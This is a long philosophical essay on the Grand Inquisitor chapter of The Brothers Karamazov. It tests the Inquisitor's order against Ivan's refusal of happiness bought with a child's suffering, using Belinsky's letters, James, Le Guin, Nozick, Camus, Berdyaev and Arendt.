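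De Maistre's Count complains about the suffering in God's world but still accepts that world. De Maistre himself accepted innocent suffering as God's will, held that God had given earthly rulers the task of punishing wrongdoers, and wrote a defence of the Spanish Inquisition. A person can therefore come to support an Inquisitor by accepting the world's suffering rather than rebelling against it.

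### Belinsky's letters of 1841

Belinsky (1811–1848) was the most important Russian critic of his time. For some years he had followed the German philosopher Hegel, who described history as the gradual unfolding of reason. Belinsky took this to mean he should reconcile himself to the world as it was, including the tsar's government. By 1841 he was furious with himself, and said so in letters to his friend Vasily Botkin. Philip Rahv translated three of them for *Partisan Review* in 1960 as *Letters to V. P. Botkin*, and explained that Belinsky could speak freely in letters, while the censors forced him to disguise his ideas in print.

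On 1 March, Belinsky wrote that Hegel's "Universal" is a Moloch, a god who devours human sacrifices, and throws people away like an old pair of trousers after using them. He said that if he ever reached the top rung of the ladder of development, he would demand an account of every victim of history, chance, superstition, the Inquisition and Philip II of Spain. Otherwise he would throw himself off head first. He did not want happiness even as a gift unless he could be at ease about each of his brothers. He had heard that discord is a condition of harmony, and replied that this might please music lovers, but not the people whose lives have to supply the discord.

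This is very close to Ivan's protest against manuring the soil for somebody else's harmony. But Belinsky was rejecting a philosophy of history rather than a place in heaven, and he was partly complaining on his own behalf, asking what good it did him that reason would triumph some day when he was so badly off now. At this point his refusal went along with admiration for relatively free governments. He attacked the Prussian government as an enemy of liberty and called the United States the most rationally governed country, with England and France next.

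By 28 June, less than four months later, Belinsky had been reading Plutarch's lives of Greek and Roman heroes, and the book had driven him wild. He told Botkin that he was beginning to love mankind in the manner of Marat, the French revolutionary journalist who called for mass executions. To make the smallest part of mankind happy, he would attack the rest "with fire and sword". A few lines later he denounced monarchy, writing that men ought to be brothers and that he felt he would certainly become a tyrant if he were a king.

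On 8 September, Belinsky announced that socialism had become "the idea of ideas" for him and had absorbed history, religion and philosophy. He looked forward to a world without rich and poor or kings and subjects, and he thought it ridiculous to expect this to come about without bloodshed. "Men are so witless that they must be forcibly led to happiness," he wrote, and he asked what the blood of thousands was compared with the degradation and suffering of millions.

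In March, Belinsky would not accept the triumph of reason without an account of every victim. Just over six months later, he was ready to sacrifice thousands more people and justify it by the good of millions. Rahv sees him as a forerunner of Lenin's revolutionary morality, but also calls it inconsistent to seek a world of love and justice through bloodshed. Seeking it that way is also inconsistent with the March letter, so Belinsky cannot have reached his belief in force simply by extending the letter's argument. He had to give up its demand that every victim be accounted for.

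His temperament explains some of the change. He told Botkin that his nature always ran to extremes and that he took up each new idea with a convert's fanaticism. In March, in the letter that contains his refusal, he was already imagining force against those who disagreed with him. He wrote that, if he had the power, it would go ill with people who still thought as he had a year earlier.

The Marxist writer Georgy Plekhanov, in *Belinski and Rational Reality* (1897), attributed Belinsky's turn to socialism to a gap in his theory. After breaking with Hegel's conclusions, Belinsky wanted an ideal based on how society was actually developing. Nobody had yet worked out how to find one, so he fell back on the utopian socialists, who appealed to human nature instead. This may explain his socialism, but not his enthusiasm for Marat.

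Belinsky's case shows that one person can make Ivan's protest and, within months, want to force people to be happy. But the protest may not have caused the change. Belinsky was an excitable convert who was reading about heroes and revolutions, and he might have come to admire Marat anyway. He later moved on from the mood of that summer and, according to the encyclopedia entry *Belinskii, Vissarion Grigor'evich (1811–1848)*, called for radical reforms toward democracy and socialism.

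Even in September, he was not quite an Inquisitor. He wanted to use force to get rid of masters so that people could live as brothers, whereas the Inquisitor wants a permanent class of masters to take charge of everyone's conscience. But both thought people too foolish to become happy on their own.

### What Dostoevsky knew of Belinsky

Dostoevsky could have read the letter of 1 March. The scholar Alexander Pypin printed most of it in *Vestnik Evropy* in February 1875, and it appeared again in his biography of Belinsky in 1876. In a notebook of 1875–76, Dostoevsky defended Belinsky against Vasily Avseenko, a critic who had reviewed Pypin's work in *The Russian Messenger*, so he was following the argument about that work. Sharavin and colleagues confidently infer that he read the letter. Their evidence does not cover the letters of June and September, and Dostoevsky may never have seen the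 sentence about leading people to happiness by force.

Dostoevsky did know Belinsky, whom he met in 1845 after his first novel, *Poor Folk*, had delighted him. By then Belinsky's views had changed again. *Dostoevsky's Socialism* (1965) describes how the atheism of the German philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach was replacing the religious French socialism that had inspired Belinsky in 1841. He had written that year of Christ handing his power to the Father in a new world, but by 1845 the words "religion" and "God" made him think of darkness, chains and the knout.

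In 1873 Dostoevsky described his talks with Belinsky in a sketch called "Old People". One evening Belinsky screamed at him that it is cruel to load people with sins when society is so badly organised that they cannot help doing evil. He added that if Christ were born in their day he would be the most ordinary of men. A friend objected that Christ would join the socialists and lead them, and Belinsky agreed. More than thirty years after these talks, Dostoevsky had Ivan tell a story in which Christ returns and finds that the people in charge do not want him. In his 1954 *Partisan Review* essay, Rahv also finds a direct echo of Belinsky in the Inquisitor's prediction that wise men will one day declare that there is no crime and no sin, only hunger.

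In the same sketch, Dostoevsky explained how he thought this kind of compassion threatens freedom. Belinsky held that society drives people to do evil, so they are not morally responsible for it. Dostoevsky reasoned that if people are not responsible for their actions, they are not free. He was sure Belinsky understood this, yet he wrote that Belinsky also believed with his whole being that socialism would give the individual more freedom than ever.

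Belinsky's reasoning links pity to the loss of freedom more clearly than anything in the letters to Lyubimov, but it begins by excusing people who do wrong, and Ivan does not excuse the general. He blames adults because they have eaten the apple, while the Inquisitor asks how the weak can be at fault. To reach the Inquisitor's position by Belinsky's reasoning, Ivan would first have to stop being angry with the people who tortured the children.

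## Does the Inquisitor's order pass Ivan's own test?

The Inquisitor's order fails the test Ivan sets Alyosha at the end of "Rebellion". Ivan asks whether Alyosha would torture one child to death to make everyone else happy, and Alyosha says he would not. The Inquisitor burned almost a hundred people the day before he arrested Christ, and he expects to burn more. The Inquisitor could reply that his position is different because he did not create the world, and people will go on suffering if he does nothing. That gives him a reason to do something about suffering, but it doesn't justify burning people.

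### Both halves of the architect question

In Standard Ebooks' text of the chapter, Ivan asks Alyosha to imagine that he is creating "a fabric of human destiny" that will finally give people happiness, peace and rest. The only way to build it is to torture one tiny creature to death, and Ivan suggests the girl who beat her breast in the privy. Nobody will ever avenge her tears. Ivan asks whether Alyosha would agree to be the architect, and Alyosha softly says he would not.

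Ivan then asks whether Alyosha can admit the idea that the people who will live in the building would agree to accept happiness that depends on a child's blood, and then stay happy forever. Alyosha says he cannot admit that either.

When Alyosha refuses to build, he is deciding what he would do. His answer about the inhabitants sounds more like a prediction, and it could be wrong, since millions of people might accept the bargain and feel no guilt. He may also mean that they would have no right to accept it. Ivan needs to ask about the inhabitants because, like them, he has a ticket to a world someone else designed.

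### The Inquisitor's figures

The Inquisitor expects thousands of millions of happy people and a hundred thousand unhappy rulers. When he imagines defending himself at the Last Judgement, he speaks of a thousand million happy people, which is still ten thousand for each ruler. Deaths by burning hardly change the total. Ivan says the fires burned every day in Seville at that time, but even if the Church killed a hundred people a day for a century, it would kill about 3.65 million, or one for every 270 or so of the thousand million.

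Someone who simply added up happiness and suffering might therefore approve of the plan. But the Inquisitor would have to be right about how happy his subjects will be, and he himself says they will huddle close to their rulers in fear and tremble at their anger. He would also have to show that no gentler arrangement could make people as happy.

None of this arithmetic matters under Ivan's rule, because one victim is enough reason to refuse. The Inquisitor also offers worse terms than Ivan did on most points. Ivan's architect kills one child, once, and everyone else may be happy forever. The Inquisitor kills people by the hundred, cannot guarantee his plan will work, and believes his subjects will find nothing but death beyond the grave. If Alyosha was right to turn down Ivan's bargain, he should turn down the Inquisitor's too, unless it is better in some way the numbers don't measure.

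### Adults and volunteers

Ivan says that he took the case of children only to make his argument clearer, which doesn't mean that he permits burning adults. The Inquisitor, who burned adults, could still argue that Ivan's test may protect only children, since Ivan also said that adults have eaten the apple and the devil can take them. But Dostoevsky did not think the victim had to be a child. In his Pushkin speech, which Kimball reproduces, the victim is an old man who is "not a Shakespeare" and may even look ridiculous, and Dostoevsky says that Tatyana would refuse to ruin him even if her own happiness were infinitely greater than his unhappiness.

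The Inquisitor would struggle to use this defence anyway. He regards most adults as children who are not to blame for their weakness, so many of the people he burned were children by his own standard. He cannot easily call them guilty either. In Standard Ebooks' text of the poem, Ivan says that the heretics of the time denied miracles. The Inquisitor does not believe in God and presumably doubts miracles too, so he burns people for saying something close to what he thinks himself. He also plans to burn Christ, whom Ivan has just called "the One without sin", the next morning, and gives this up only after Christ kisses him.

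The Inquisitor has a better case on the hundred thousand rulers. They are miserable, but they chose their misery, as he did when he left the desert and joined them. People may accept burdens that nobody may force on them. Alyosha relies on the same idea when he says the edifice rests on Christ, who gave his own blood. So the rulers' unhappiness doesn't count against the Inquisitor the way the girl's suffering counts against the architect.

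Later generations of rulers pose a difficulty, since a recruit cannot judge whether he wants to carry the secret until he has heard it, and by then he cannot unlearn it. But even if every ruler truly volunteers, he consents only for himself, and the heretics did not volunteer.

### Repairing a world that somebody else made

Before creation there was nobody to rescue, so if God had refused to build a world on a child's suffering, his refusal would have hurt no one. The Inquisitor lives in a world where people already go hungry and kill one another over their gods, and they will go on doing so if he refuses to act. He can fairly say that he is trying to repair an existing world, while Ivan's question is about creating one.

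This is his best defence, but Ivan's wording doesn't clearly exclude repairs. He speaks of giving people peace and rest "at last", as if they already existed and had been waiting for it. Larmore, in Evdokimova and Golstein's collection, thinks Ivan has in mind the utopian and revolutionary programmes of his day, whose supporters wanted to rebuild an existing society. Dostoevsky himself applied the question to people already in trouble when he asked it about Tatyana's unhappy marriage.

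The defence shows that the Inquisitor has a reason to act that a creator would lack, but it does not settle what he may do to people in acting on it. A surgeon also repairs damage he did not cause, and this does not allow him to cut up a healthy passer-by to help his patients.

### Killing people and letting them die

The surgeon example depends on a distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Someone who holds a swimmer's head under water does harm, while someone who watches a stranger drown when they could have thrown a rope allows it. Either could have prevented the death, and philosophers disagree about whether the difference matters morally. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, hold that doing harm is in itself no worse than allowing it.

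The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a pair of cases from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to drown his cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him to drown. Most people struggle to see how Jones behaved any better than Smith, and Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Warren Quinn replied that the distinction is about what it takes to justify an action. Jones is as bad as Smith because neither has any excuse, but a strong reason, such as saving other people, may justify letting someone die without justifying killing him.

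Philippa Foot's example of a judge is closer to the Inquisitor's situation than her example of a runaway trolley. Rioters will kill five innocent people unless the judge frames and executes one innocent man. Foot thought the execution would be wrong because the judge would be killing one person, whereas if he refused he would only be allowing five to die. The Inquisitor says that people slaughter one another because they cannot bear to worship different gods, and he burns dissenters to keep everyone in one faith. Foot thought the trolley's driver may steer it away from five people and towards one, but the driver will kill somebody whichever way he steers, while the Inquisitor could leave the heretics alone.

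If Quinn and Foot are right, the Inquisitor is open to a harsher charge than the one Ivan makes against God. In Ivan's stories, parents and landowners torture the children, and God lets them. Ivan makes the builder himself responsible for the torture only in the architect question. A believer might call this change unfair to God, but Ivan could answer that a creator is more than a bystander, since he made the parents as well as the girl. The encyclopedia notes that people who say God "just allowed" a murder are usually distinguishing between making it possible and making it certain, which is not the same as distinguishing between doing and allowing.

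The Inquisitor would do better to side with the consequentialists. If letting people starve and fight is as bad as killing them, he should choose whichever course leaves fewer dead. He could add that Ivan has no right to object, because Ivan blames God for suffering that God only allowed. But Ivan can blame God without accepting the Inquisitor's reasoning, just as we can condemn a man for not throwing a rope to a drowning child and still deny that he should have drowned someone else to reach her. An all-powerful God could have opened the privy door without hurting anyone, while the Inquisitor says he can save people only by burning others.

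### The people who never learn the price

The Inquisitor burns people in public but hides the reason. His subjects think the Church is punishing God's enemies, when it is killing people to keep the public peace.

The Inquisitor avoids Ivan's question about whether people would accept happiness that depends on the suffering of others. Nobody tells them that their happiness depends on it, so they can neither accept nor refuse the arrangement. The crowd's approval of the burning shows only that they would accept a punishment that God wanted.

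The Inquisitor says he lies to the people to make them happy, and he clearly doubts that they would be happy if they knew the truth. In his order, the rulers who know the secret are miserable, and only people who do not know it are happy. This fits Alyosha's answer that people could not knowingly accept such a bargain and stay happy. It does not prove Alyosha right, because the rulers suffer from having to lie and from knowing good and evil, and the Inquisitor never mentions grief for the heretics.

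Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), explains what is wrong with such secrecy even when the deceived person gains by it. You are using someone as a means if he would refuse to deal with you once he knew what you were using him for, even if he gets enough in return to satisfy him. The Inquisitor expects the people who welcomed Christ to help burn him. He doesn't intend to tell them why Christ came or why the Church wants him gone, so he is both deceiving them and using them to kill a man they love.

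The Inquisitor also plans a society in which hardly anybody could ask Ivan's question. Larmore argues that Ivan contradicts the Inquisitor's low view of people by caring about the children. The children are strangers to Ivan, nobody has ordered him to care, and he judges their treatment by his own conscience. The Inquisitor's subjects will have left that judgement to their rulers.

### William James's lost soul

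In *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891), the American philosopher and psychologist William James imagines a bargain much like Ivan's. Suppose someone offered us a world happier than any utopian writer had described, with millions permanently happy on the one condition that "a certain lost soul on the far-off edge of things" lived a life of lonely torture. James says that we might feel an impulse to grab at this happiness, but we would at once feel how hideous it would be to enjoy it after deliberately accepting such a deal.

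James mentions the lost soul while discussing where moral feelings come from. Some psychologists had traced them all to pleasure and pain, arguing that people learned to call things good by associating them with comfort. James thinks this explains many moral ideas but not all of them, and he uses the lost soul as an example of a feeling it cannot explain. Readers often take the example as an argument against utilitarianism, but later in the same address James says that there are no absolute evils, and the only unconditional commandment he recognises is to seek "the very largest total universe of good which we can see".

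A rule like that might seem to favour the bargain, since the good of millions is larger than the good of one. James could reply that the total must also include the millions' revulsion. He thinks that things are good because somebody wants them, and people who find their own happiness hideous have not got what they want. This reply works only if they know about the lost soul. If someone hides it from them, they feel no revulsion, and the total favours torture. James calls the enjoyment hideous when people accept the bargain "deliberately", and the Inquisitor makes sure that his subjects never accept it that way.

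James has another objection to rulers like the Inquisitor. He says that a philosopher who chooses wrongly will soon find out from "the cries of the wounded", so people can try an arrangement, listen to the complaints and improve it. He is horrified by the idea of moralists as "pontiffs armed with the temporal power", deciding in every case which goods may survive, and he would prefer chaos forever to an order based on one thinker's rule. The Inquisitor has this power. He burns some of the people who complain and hopes to train the rest to go from tears to laughter at a sign from him, so he would have no way of discovering that he was wrong.

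### Omelas, where everyone knows

The American writer Ursula K. Le Guin based her short story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973) on James's lost soul. Omelas is a beautiful city by the sea, with no king, soldiers or secret police. Its people are intelligent adults, unlike the Inquisitor's happy babes. They keep a child of nearly ten locked in a small room under the city. The child is naked and covered in sores, lives on half a bowl of corn meal and grease a day, and is terrified of two mops in the corner. It remembers its mother's voice and sometimes promises to be good if they will let it out. The terms forbid even a kind word to the child, and if anyone brought it into the sunlight and comforted it, the city's happiness would end that day.

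Everyone in Omelas knows this. Adults explain it to children between eight and twelve, and many of the young go to see the child. They come home crying or furious and may brood about it for years. Most gradually accept it, telling themselves that the child is too damaged to enjoy freedom and that it would be wrong to throw away the happiness of thousands for one person's chance at happiness.

Le Guin thus imagines people who do what Alyosha could not admit anyone would do. They learn that their happiness depends on a child's suffering, accept it and remain happy. Her story cannot prove that real people would behave this way, but her characters' excuses are familiar enough to make it believable. If she is right, the Inquisitor may be keeping his secret unnecessarily, because his subjects might learn to live with the truth. But the citizens' consent would not by itself make the bargain acceptable,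 because the child in the basement has not agreed to it.

A few people instead walk out of the city alone after seeing the child, and do not come back. Like Ivan, they give up a happiness that depends on someone else's suffering. But they leave the child where it is, and their refusal does not help it. Shoshana Knapp (1985), in *The Morality of Creation*, asks why they do not stay and fight, and suggests that to challenge Omelas they would have to acknowledge it and so give it a kind of sanction. This is unconvincing, since someone who breaks down a prison door does not show approval of the prison. A better excuse is that freeing the child would ruin everyone else in the city, including the other children.

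Le Guin said she had forgotten Dostoevsky when she wrote the story and had James in mind. Knapp doubts that she had forgotten him completely, because she replaced James's lost soul with a small child in a filthy locked room. Knapp also points out that nobody in James's version is responsible for the terms of the bargain, whereas Ivan can return his ticket to God. Like Ivan's God, the Inquisitor is responsible for the terms. He helped to write them and could stop the burnings tomorrow, whereas the people of Omelas find their terms already fixed.

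Crooked Timber's *Psychomyths and Thought Experiments* (2018) argues that Dostoevsky and Le Guin object to meaningless suffering itself, and are not setting people's rights against good consequences. It reasons that children have no more rights than adults do, so a writer concerned with rights would have no reason to choose children as examples. But Ivan chooses children because they have done nothing to deserve their suffering, which is a point about justice. If he objected only to the amount of suffering, the Inquisitor could satisfy him by promising less of it.

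### Adding up separate lives

People often accept pain or go without something now for a greater benefit later, as when they go to the dentist or save for old age. Nozick argues that this doesn't justify making some people in a society suffer so that others gain more, because a society is not a big person who feels both the pain and the benefit. It consists of individual people, each with one life. If someone uses one of them for the benefit of others, that person suffers and the others gain, but no one gets a benefit that makes up for their own suffering.

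Philosophers call this the separateness of persons. John Rawls also used it against utilitarianism. He says in *A Theory of Justice*, in a passage quoted in *Exotic Journeys*, that justice does not let the advantages of many outweigh "the sacrifices imposed on a few". Rawls and Nozick built very different political theories on this idea, and *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory* traces the difference to what each thought was morally important about being a person. But both would reject the Inquisitor's calculation, because a burned heretic gets nothing from the songs and dances of people who live after him.

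Rawls wanted people to test principles of justice on society as a whole rather than on small cases. T. R. Edward discusses the objection that Rawls then cannot appeal to the wrong done to one individual. A supporter of the Inquisitor might similarly object that Ivan judges the whole of history by one girl. However, a plan for a whole society is also a plan for each person in it, so someone has to be able to explain why she was the one who suffered.

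Thomas Nagel thought that Nozick's argument proved too little. In *Libertarianism Without Foundations*, Nagel (1981) writes that nobody needs "the silly idea of a social entity" to compare gains and losses between people. Most of us believe, and it is hard to deny, that it is worse for ten people to suffer a harm than for one person to suffer it. So the separateness of persons cannot show that numbers never matter, although it may still show that they do not entitle anyone to sacrifice whomever he likes.

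The consequentialist can then ask Ivan a harder version of his own question. Suppose that by torturing one girl to death, the architect would save ten other girls from the same death. If he refuses, he avoids torturing anyone, but ten girls die who are as innocent as the one he spared. They too have separate lives, and each could ask why his conscience was worth more than her life. This is much harder to refuse than what Ivan offered Alyosha, which was happiness and rest for people in general.

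Nozick calls the view that we should violate one person's rights whenever this prevents more violations a "utilitarianism of rights". He admits that rejecting it can look irrational, since someone who cares about rights might be expected to want as few violations as possible. But he thinks rights limit what each of us may do to others, which is the kind of restriction Tracy finds in Ivan's speech. In a footnote, he leaves open whether such limits still hold when they would lead to a "catastrophic moral horror". Ivan's rule makes no exception for such cases, and it becomes very hard to defend when breaking it would save enough other children.

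The Inquisitor has not shown that he is in that situation. He predicts that free people will drench the earth with blood. If he were sure that a hundred burnings would prevent a million murders, Ivan could not easily dismiss his argument, but the Inquisitor has only his prophecy. Much of what he offers in return for the burnings is bread, games and relief from difficult decisions, which is closer to the bargain Alyosha refused than to the rescue of ten girls.

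Dostoevsky noticed that a refusal can leave a victim. In the Pushkin speech, he raises the objection that Onegin is unhappy too, so Tatyana has saved her husband and ruined the man she loves. He calls this "another question, perhaps the most important in the poem". He then argues that she could not have made Onegin happy, because Onegin does not really love her and would soon have tired of her. Even if he is right about Onegin, this does not settle what she should have done if she could have saved him.

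## Must a revolt against suffering end in domination?

A revolt against suffering does not have to end in domination. Ivan refuses the promised harmony without taking control of anyone. But several twentieth-century writers, looking back at revolutions and labour camps, thought protests like his lead to domination, and disagreed about why.

People who say that revolt against suffering leads to domination have also meant different things by "lead". If the link is logical, anyone who makes Ivan's protest but rejects the Inquisitor's project contradicts himself, so one person who does both consistently is enough to refute the claim. If the link is psychological, people who protest in this way tend to become domineering whether or not they have good reasons, and one gentle protester is weak evidence against the claim. If the link is historical, the claim is only that certain people went from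 protest to tyranny by certain steps, which historians can check.

### Camus and the empty throne

In *The Rebel* (1951), Albert Camus tried to explain how people who had begun by demanding justice came to run slave camps. He thought the trouble began with *metaphysical rebellion*, his term for a protest against the human condition and creation as a whole. Ivan was one of his main examples.

Camus starts from Ivan's demand for justice. He says earlier literary rebels answered God's cruelty with pride or with evil of their own, but Ivan puts God on trial out of love and places justice above God. Ivan also refuses a salvation that leaves other people in hell, a position Camus shortens to "everyone or no one".

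Ivan still has to live somehow after refusing eternal life. He believes that there can be no virtue without immortality, and Camus thinks he concludes that everything is permitted, so Ivan, who trembled at a child's pain, can no longer object to murder. Camus then argues that rebels who reject the master of the world must overthrow him and become God themselves, which means recognising no law except their own. For Camus, this reasoning eventually leads to the Grand Inquisitors, who decide that people will be happy only when somebody conquers and unites the world. Because they think everything is permitted, they will use any means to do it.

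Camus distinguishes Ivan from the rebels who try to rebuild creation. He writes that Ivan's plot to take God's throne "remains completely moral" and that Ivan "does not want to reform anything in creation". Ivan claims only the right to free himself and the rest of mankind morally. For Camus, the rebellion moves from ethics into politics when people who have accepted both "everything is permitted" and "everyone or no one" set out to rebuild creation.

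In places Camus makes it sound inevitable that revolt ends in domination. He says that once Ivan has posed the problem, "the consequence must follow". But he says there is no need to develop the arguments that lead from becoming God to accepting crime, and a sceptic would want to see them. He also notices a gap in Ivan's reasoning and does not close it. Ivan reasons as though immortality did not exist, when he has said only that he would refuse it if it did. Even if virtue depends on immortality, Ivan's refusal does not undermine virtue, because refusing immortality does not show that it doesn't exist.

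The idea of "everyone or no one" explains more. Someone who cannot bear to be happy while others are excluded can either stay outside with them, as Ivan does, or bring everyone in. If he chooses to bring everyone in, he must decide what to do about those who do not want to come, which gives him a motive for force that Ivan lacks. But nothing in Ivan's refusal favours that choice, and returning his own ticket requires nothing of anyone else.

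Camus supports his account with a remark from early in the novel, that if Alyosha had decided there was no God or immortality, he would at once have become an atheist and a socialist. The narrator is describing the character of Alyosha, who acts on his beliefs more than Ivan does. The remark is decent evidence that Dostoevsky saw a psychological link between denying God and socialism in people of a certain temperament. But Ivan's refusal does not require denying God.

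Much of the rest of *The Rebel* is history, and Camus's argument is stronger there. *Prometheus or Cain?* (Ward, 1991) follows his explanation of how Karl Marx's protest turned into Stalin's camps. Camus admired Marx's indignation at the misery of industrial Europe. But Marx taught both that each age's ideas of justice serve its ruling class and that history would produce real justice in the end. Camus saw that people who hold both beliefs can judge a present government only by whether it brings that future closer, and by that standard a crime can become a duty.

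Camus concluded that people who demand justice become tyrants when they lack "an ethical justification of justice", by which he meant a limit on what they may do to achieve it. This is a much more modest claim than that revolt must end in domination. Ivan did recognise such a limit, since he refused to accept that a future harmony could justify a child's torture. The revolutionaries in Camus's history accept the kind of justification Ivan rejected, with a future society in place of heaven, much as Belinsky did between March and September 1841.

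His history is also open to challenge. As Ward notes, people have often blamed the camps on Stalin's betrayal of Marx, or on a Russian tradition of despotism. Many socialists in western Europe shared Marx's indignation and a good deal of his theory, yet their parties stood for election and left office when they lost. If the same ideas had such different results, local conditions must explain much of what happened in Russia.

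### If everything is lawful

Constance Garnett translates Ivan's formula as "everything is lawful", and other translators prefer "permitted". Miusov gives the fullest version in Zosima's cell. He reports Ivan as saying that no law of nature makes people love one another, and that any love on earth has come from belief in immortality. Without that belief, nothing would be immoral, not even cannibalism, and for an unbeliever, selfishness to the point of crime would be most reasonable. Zosima asks whether Ivan really thinks so, and Ivan says yes, there is no virtue if there is no immortality.

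Ivan holds that everything is permitted if people are not immortal, but he would refuse the eternal harmony even if they are. González Vallejos criticizes Camus for treating these two positions as one and so finding in Ivan a will to power that belongs only to the first.

Ivan's rebellion contradicts his doctrine that everything is permitted. The rebellion makes sense only if some things are forbidden, so someone who reasons from it to the doctrine rejects the premise he started from. Camus knows this, and calls it the contradiction that chokes Ivan. But a doctrine that contradicts the rebellion can hardly be its logical result.

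The doctrine that everything is lawful gives no reason to pursue the Inquisitor's project either. It makes selfishness reasonable, while the Inquisitor says he has given up his own salvation for the weak. Someone who accepts the doctrine may seek power or live quietly, but he has no reason to refrain from lying and burning people if something he wants requires it. So in the best version of Camus's account, pity for those who suffer gives a person the motive to take charge of them, and the doctrine removes his objections to the means. He can have both the pity and the doctrine if he minds suffering as a farmer minds hail, without blaming anyone for it. The Inquisitor comes close to this, but Ivan is too angry at the torturers to manage it.

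The two claims are logically separate, but they may still be linked psychologically, because Ivan holds both. González Vallejos himself thinks nihilism carries the compassionate Ivan along, and the murder plot gives some evidence of this. When Smerdyakov hints that he will kill Fyodor Pavlovich, Ivan says nothing and leaves town, and Smerdyakov takes his silence for approval. Camus thinks Ivan lets his father die in order to be consistent. But Ivan also loathed his father, which would explain his silence without any philosophy. Camus partly concedes this in a footnote in *Ivan Karamazov and the Rebellion against God*, a separate printing of the chapter. He calls the father infamous and says that his repugnant figure keeps coming between Ivan and Alyosha's God.

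When Smerdyakov confesses, he offers Ivan the stolen money and asks why Ivan is so alarmed, since Ivan always said that everything was permitted. Ivan is in torment and threatens to denounce him in court. A man who really believed that everything was permitted would have had no reason to be tormented. Even at his worst, Ivan tacitly allows one murder but does not try to run anybody's life.

### Berdyaev's choice between freedom and happiness

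The Russian religious philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev (1874–1948), whom Kiev University had expelled as a student for his Marxism, made the strongest case that revolt against suffering leads logically to domination. In a 1907 essay, included in Steila's Italian anthology of Russian writings on the story, *Il Grande Inquisitore* (2015), he found the Inquisitor's spirit in the Catholic Church, the tsarist autocracy and every absolute state, and also in the socialism that hoped to replace them. He wrote that the Inquisitor is present wherever people prefer happiness to freedom and wherever love of man rises up against love of God. Two years later, he accused Russian intellectuals of being willing to let truth perish if the people would live better without it. According to Slesinski's *N.A. Berdyaev* (2019), he came to see atheistic socialism as an "inverse religion" that paid lip service to freedom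 while subjecting people to an earthly paradise.

Berdyaev developed the argument in his 1923 book on Dostoevsky, and Knežević explains its main steps in *Freedom Before Being*. Forced goodness is not goodness. To be good freely, people must be able to do evil, and some will do it and make others suffer. So anyone who demands a world without suffering is, knowingly or not, demanding a world without freedom. Berdyaev also thought freedom was dangerous, because people who use it for evil become slaves to evil and lose it. But allowing only the freedom to be good leads to what he called a good necessity, in which nobody is free.

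For Berdyaev this was also an answer to Ivan's complaint against God. VoegelinView's *Nikolai Berdyaev the Primacy of Freedom* quotes him as saying "God is, because evil is." He reasoned that a wholly good world would need no God, because it would itself be God. This is a strange argument, since a world may need a God and not have one. His reply to the question of why God made people free is more interesting. Knežević traces it to Jacob Boehme, a German mystic who wrote of the *Ungrund*, a bottomless source of possibility that is neither good nor evil. Boehme placed it within God, and Berdyaev placed it outside. On Berdyaev's view God did not create freedom, so nobody can blame him for giving it to the girl's parents. But this God is not all-powerful in the usual sense, whereas the God whom Ivan accuses could have opened the privy door.

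The free-will defence rests on much the same idea as Berdyaev's, that compulsory goodness is worthless as goodness, but Berdyaev applies it to human reformers as well as to God. The idea may well be true, but it is less convincing as an objection to reformers. If a policeman drags the father away from the daughter he is beating, Berdyaev is right that the father has not become a better man, but the beating has stopped. People who want to end suffering usually need only to stop some people from doing certain things to others, not to make anyone good. A good deal of suffering also has nothing to do with anybody's choices, and a doctor who cures a child of diphtheria takes no one's freedom away.

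Berdyaev could answer that he meant a world with no suffering at all, which policemen and doctors will never produce. This is fair, but as a Christian he presumably hopes for such a world himself, because the people in heaven do not suffer. If they are free there, freedom and the absence of suffering are compatible. He can reply with his distinction between the freedom to choose between good and evil, which he connects with Adam, and the freedom of someone who has reached the good, which he connects with Christ, the second Adam. People have to pass through the first to reach the second, and nobody can force them through it. He is then objecting to skipping the first, and his claim becomes that nobody can *impose* a world without suffering and leave people free, which is much easier to believe.

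Berdyaev's argument also no longer applies to Ivan. It works against a person who has a plan to impose such a world and the power to carry it out. In "Rebellion," Ivan has neither, and asks only whether he should accept this world.

Ivan would have seen a problem with Berdyaev's own position. In the 1907 essay, Berdyaev imagines workers carrying the last bricks for a perfectly organised earthly kingdom when a man speaks up for freedom and eternity. The builders kill him. Berdyaev says that someone must speak the word of truth anyway, even if the whole edifice of human welfare collapses and the visible world falls into the abyss. He is certain that this will not happen, since only this word can save mankind. But he is willing to take the risk on behalf of everyone, including the children whose suffering Ivan refuses to accept.

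The Spectator (1934) drew the same conclusion more crudely, crediting Dostoevsky with having demonstrated, through Ivan and others, that the perfectly rational man inevitably destroys himself or other people. A novelist can make this outcome vivid and believable, but he cannot demonstrate that it is inevitable, because he decides what happens to his characters.

### Pity from a distance

The political theorist Hannah Arendt thought the danger lay in pity, which she distinguishes from compassion in *On Revolution* (1963). Compassion, in her sense, is suffering along with one particular person. It closes the distance between the two people and involves little talk. Pity is feeling sorry for others without sharing their pain, so a person can feel it for a whole class or nation at once. He can also talk about his pity at length, and may come to enjoy it.

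In Arendt's reading, Christ listens to the Grand Inquisitor in silence and answers with a kiss because he feels compassion for the man in front of him, while the Inquisitor makes speeches about millions of the weak. She compares the Inquisitor to Robespierre, who led the French revolutionary government during the Terror, when it guillotined thousands of people in the name of the suffering poor. She thinks both men lumped the sufferers together and stopped seeing them as individuals, and that someone who pities a boundless mass of people feels that any single person standing in the way of their relief hardly counts. She quotes a petition from the period that urged the revolutionary parliament to be inhuman out of pity and love for humanity, and concludes that pity has shown "a greater capacity for cruelty than cruelty itself".

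Ivan only partly fits this description. He admits that he cannot love people up close, and he takes most of his examples of suffering children from newspapers, so he keeps the distance Arendt associates with pity. But he considers the children individually. He insists on one girl in a freezing privy and refuses to let any number of happy people outweigh her. If a revolutionary who pities the masses no longer sees them as individuals, Ivan would have to stop doing so too before he could sign that petition.

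Arendt's claim is about how people come to behave, and her main evidence is the French Revolution. But feeling for one person can also lead to violence. Alyosha wants the general shot because of what happened to one boy, and parents have done terrible things for the sake of one child. Pity for masses of strangers, meanwhile, has led people to send grain to famine districts without harming anyone. Historians who explain the Terror by war, invasion and fear of traitors have another objection. If the killing rose and fell with the danger at the frontiers, pity may have featured in the revolutionaries' speeches more than it motivated their actions. Arendt did not think concern for the oppressed had to turn cruel. She recommended solidarity, a deliberate and fairly dispassionate decision to make common cause with people as equals.

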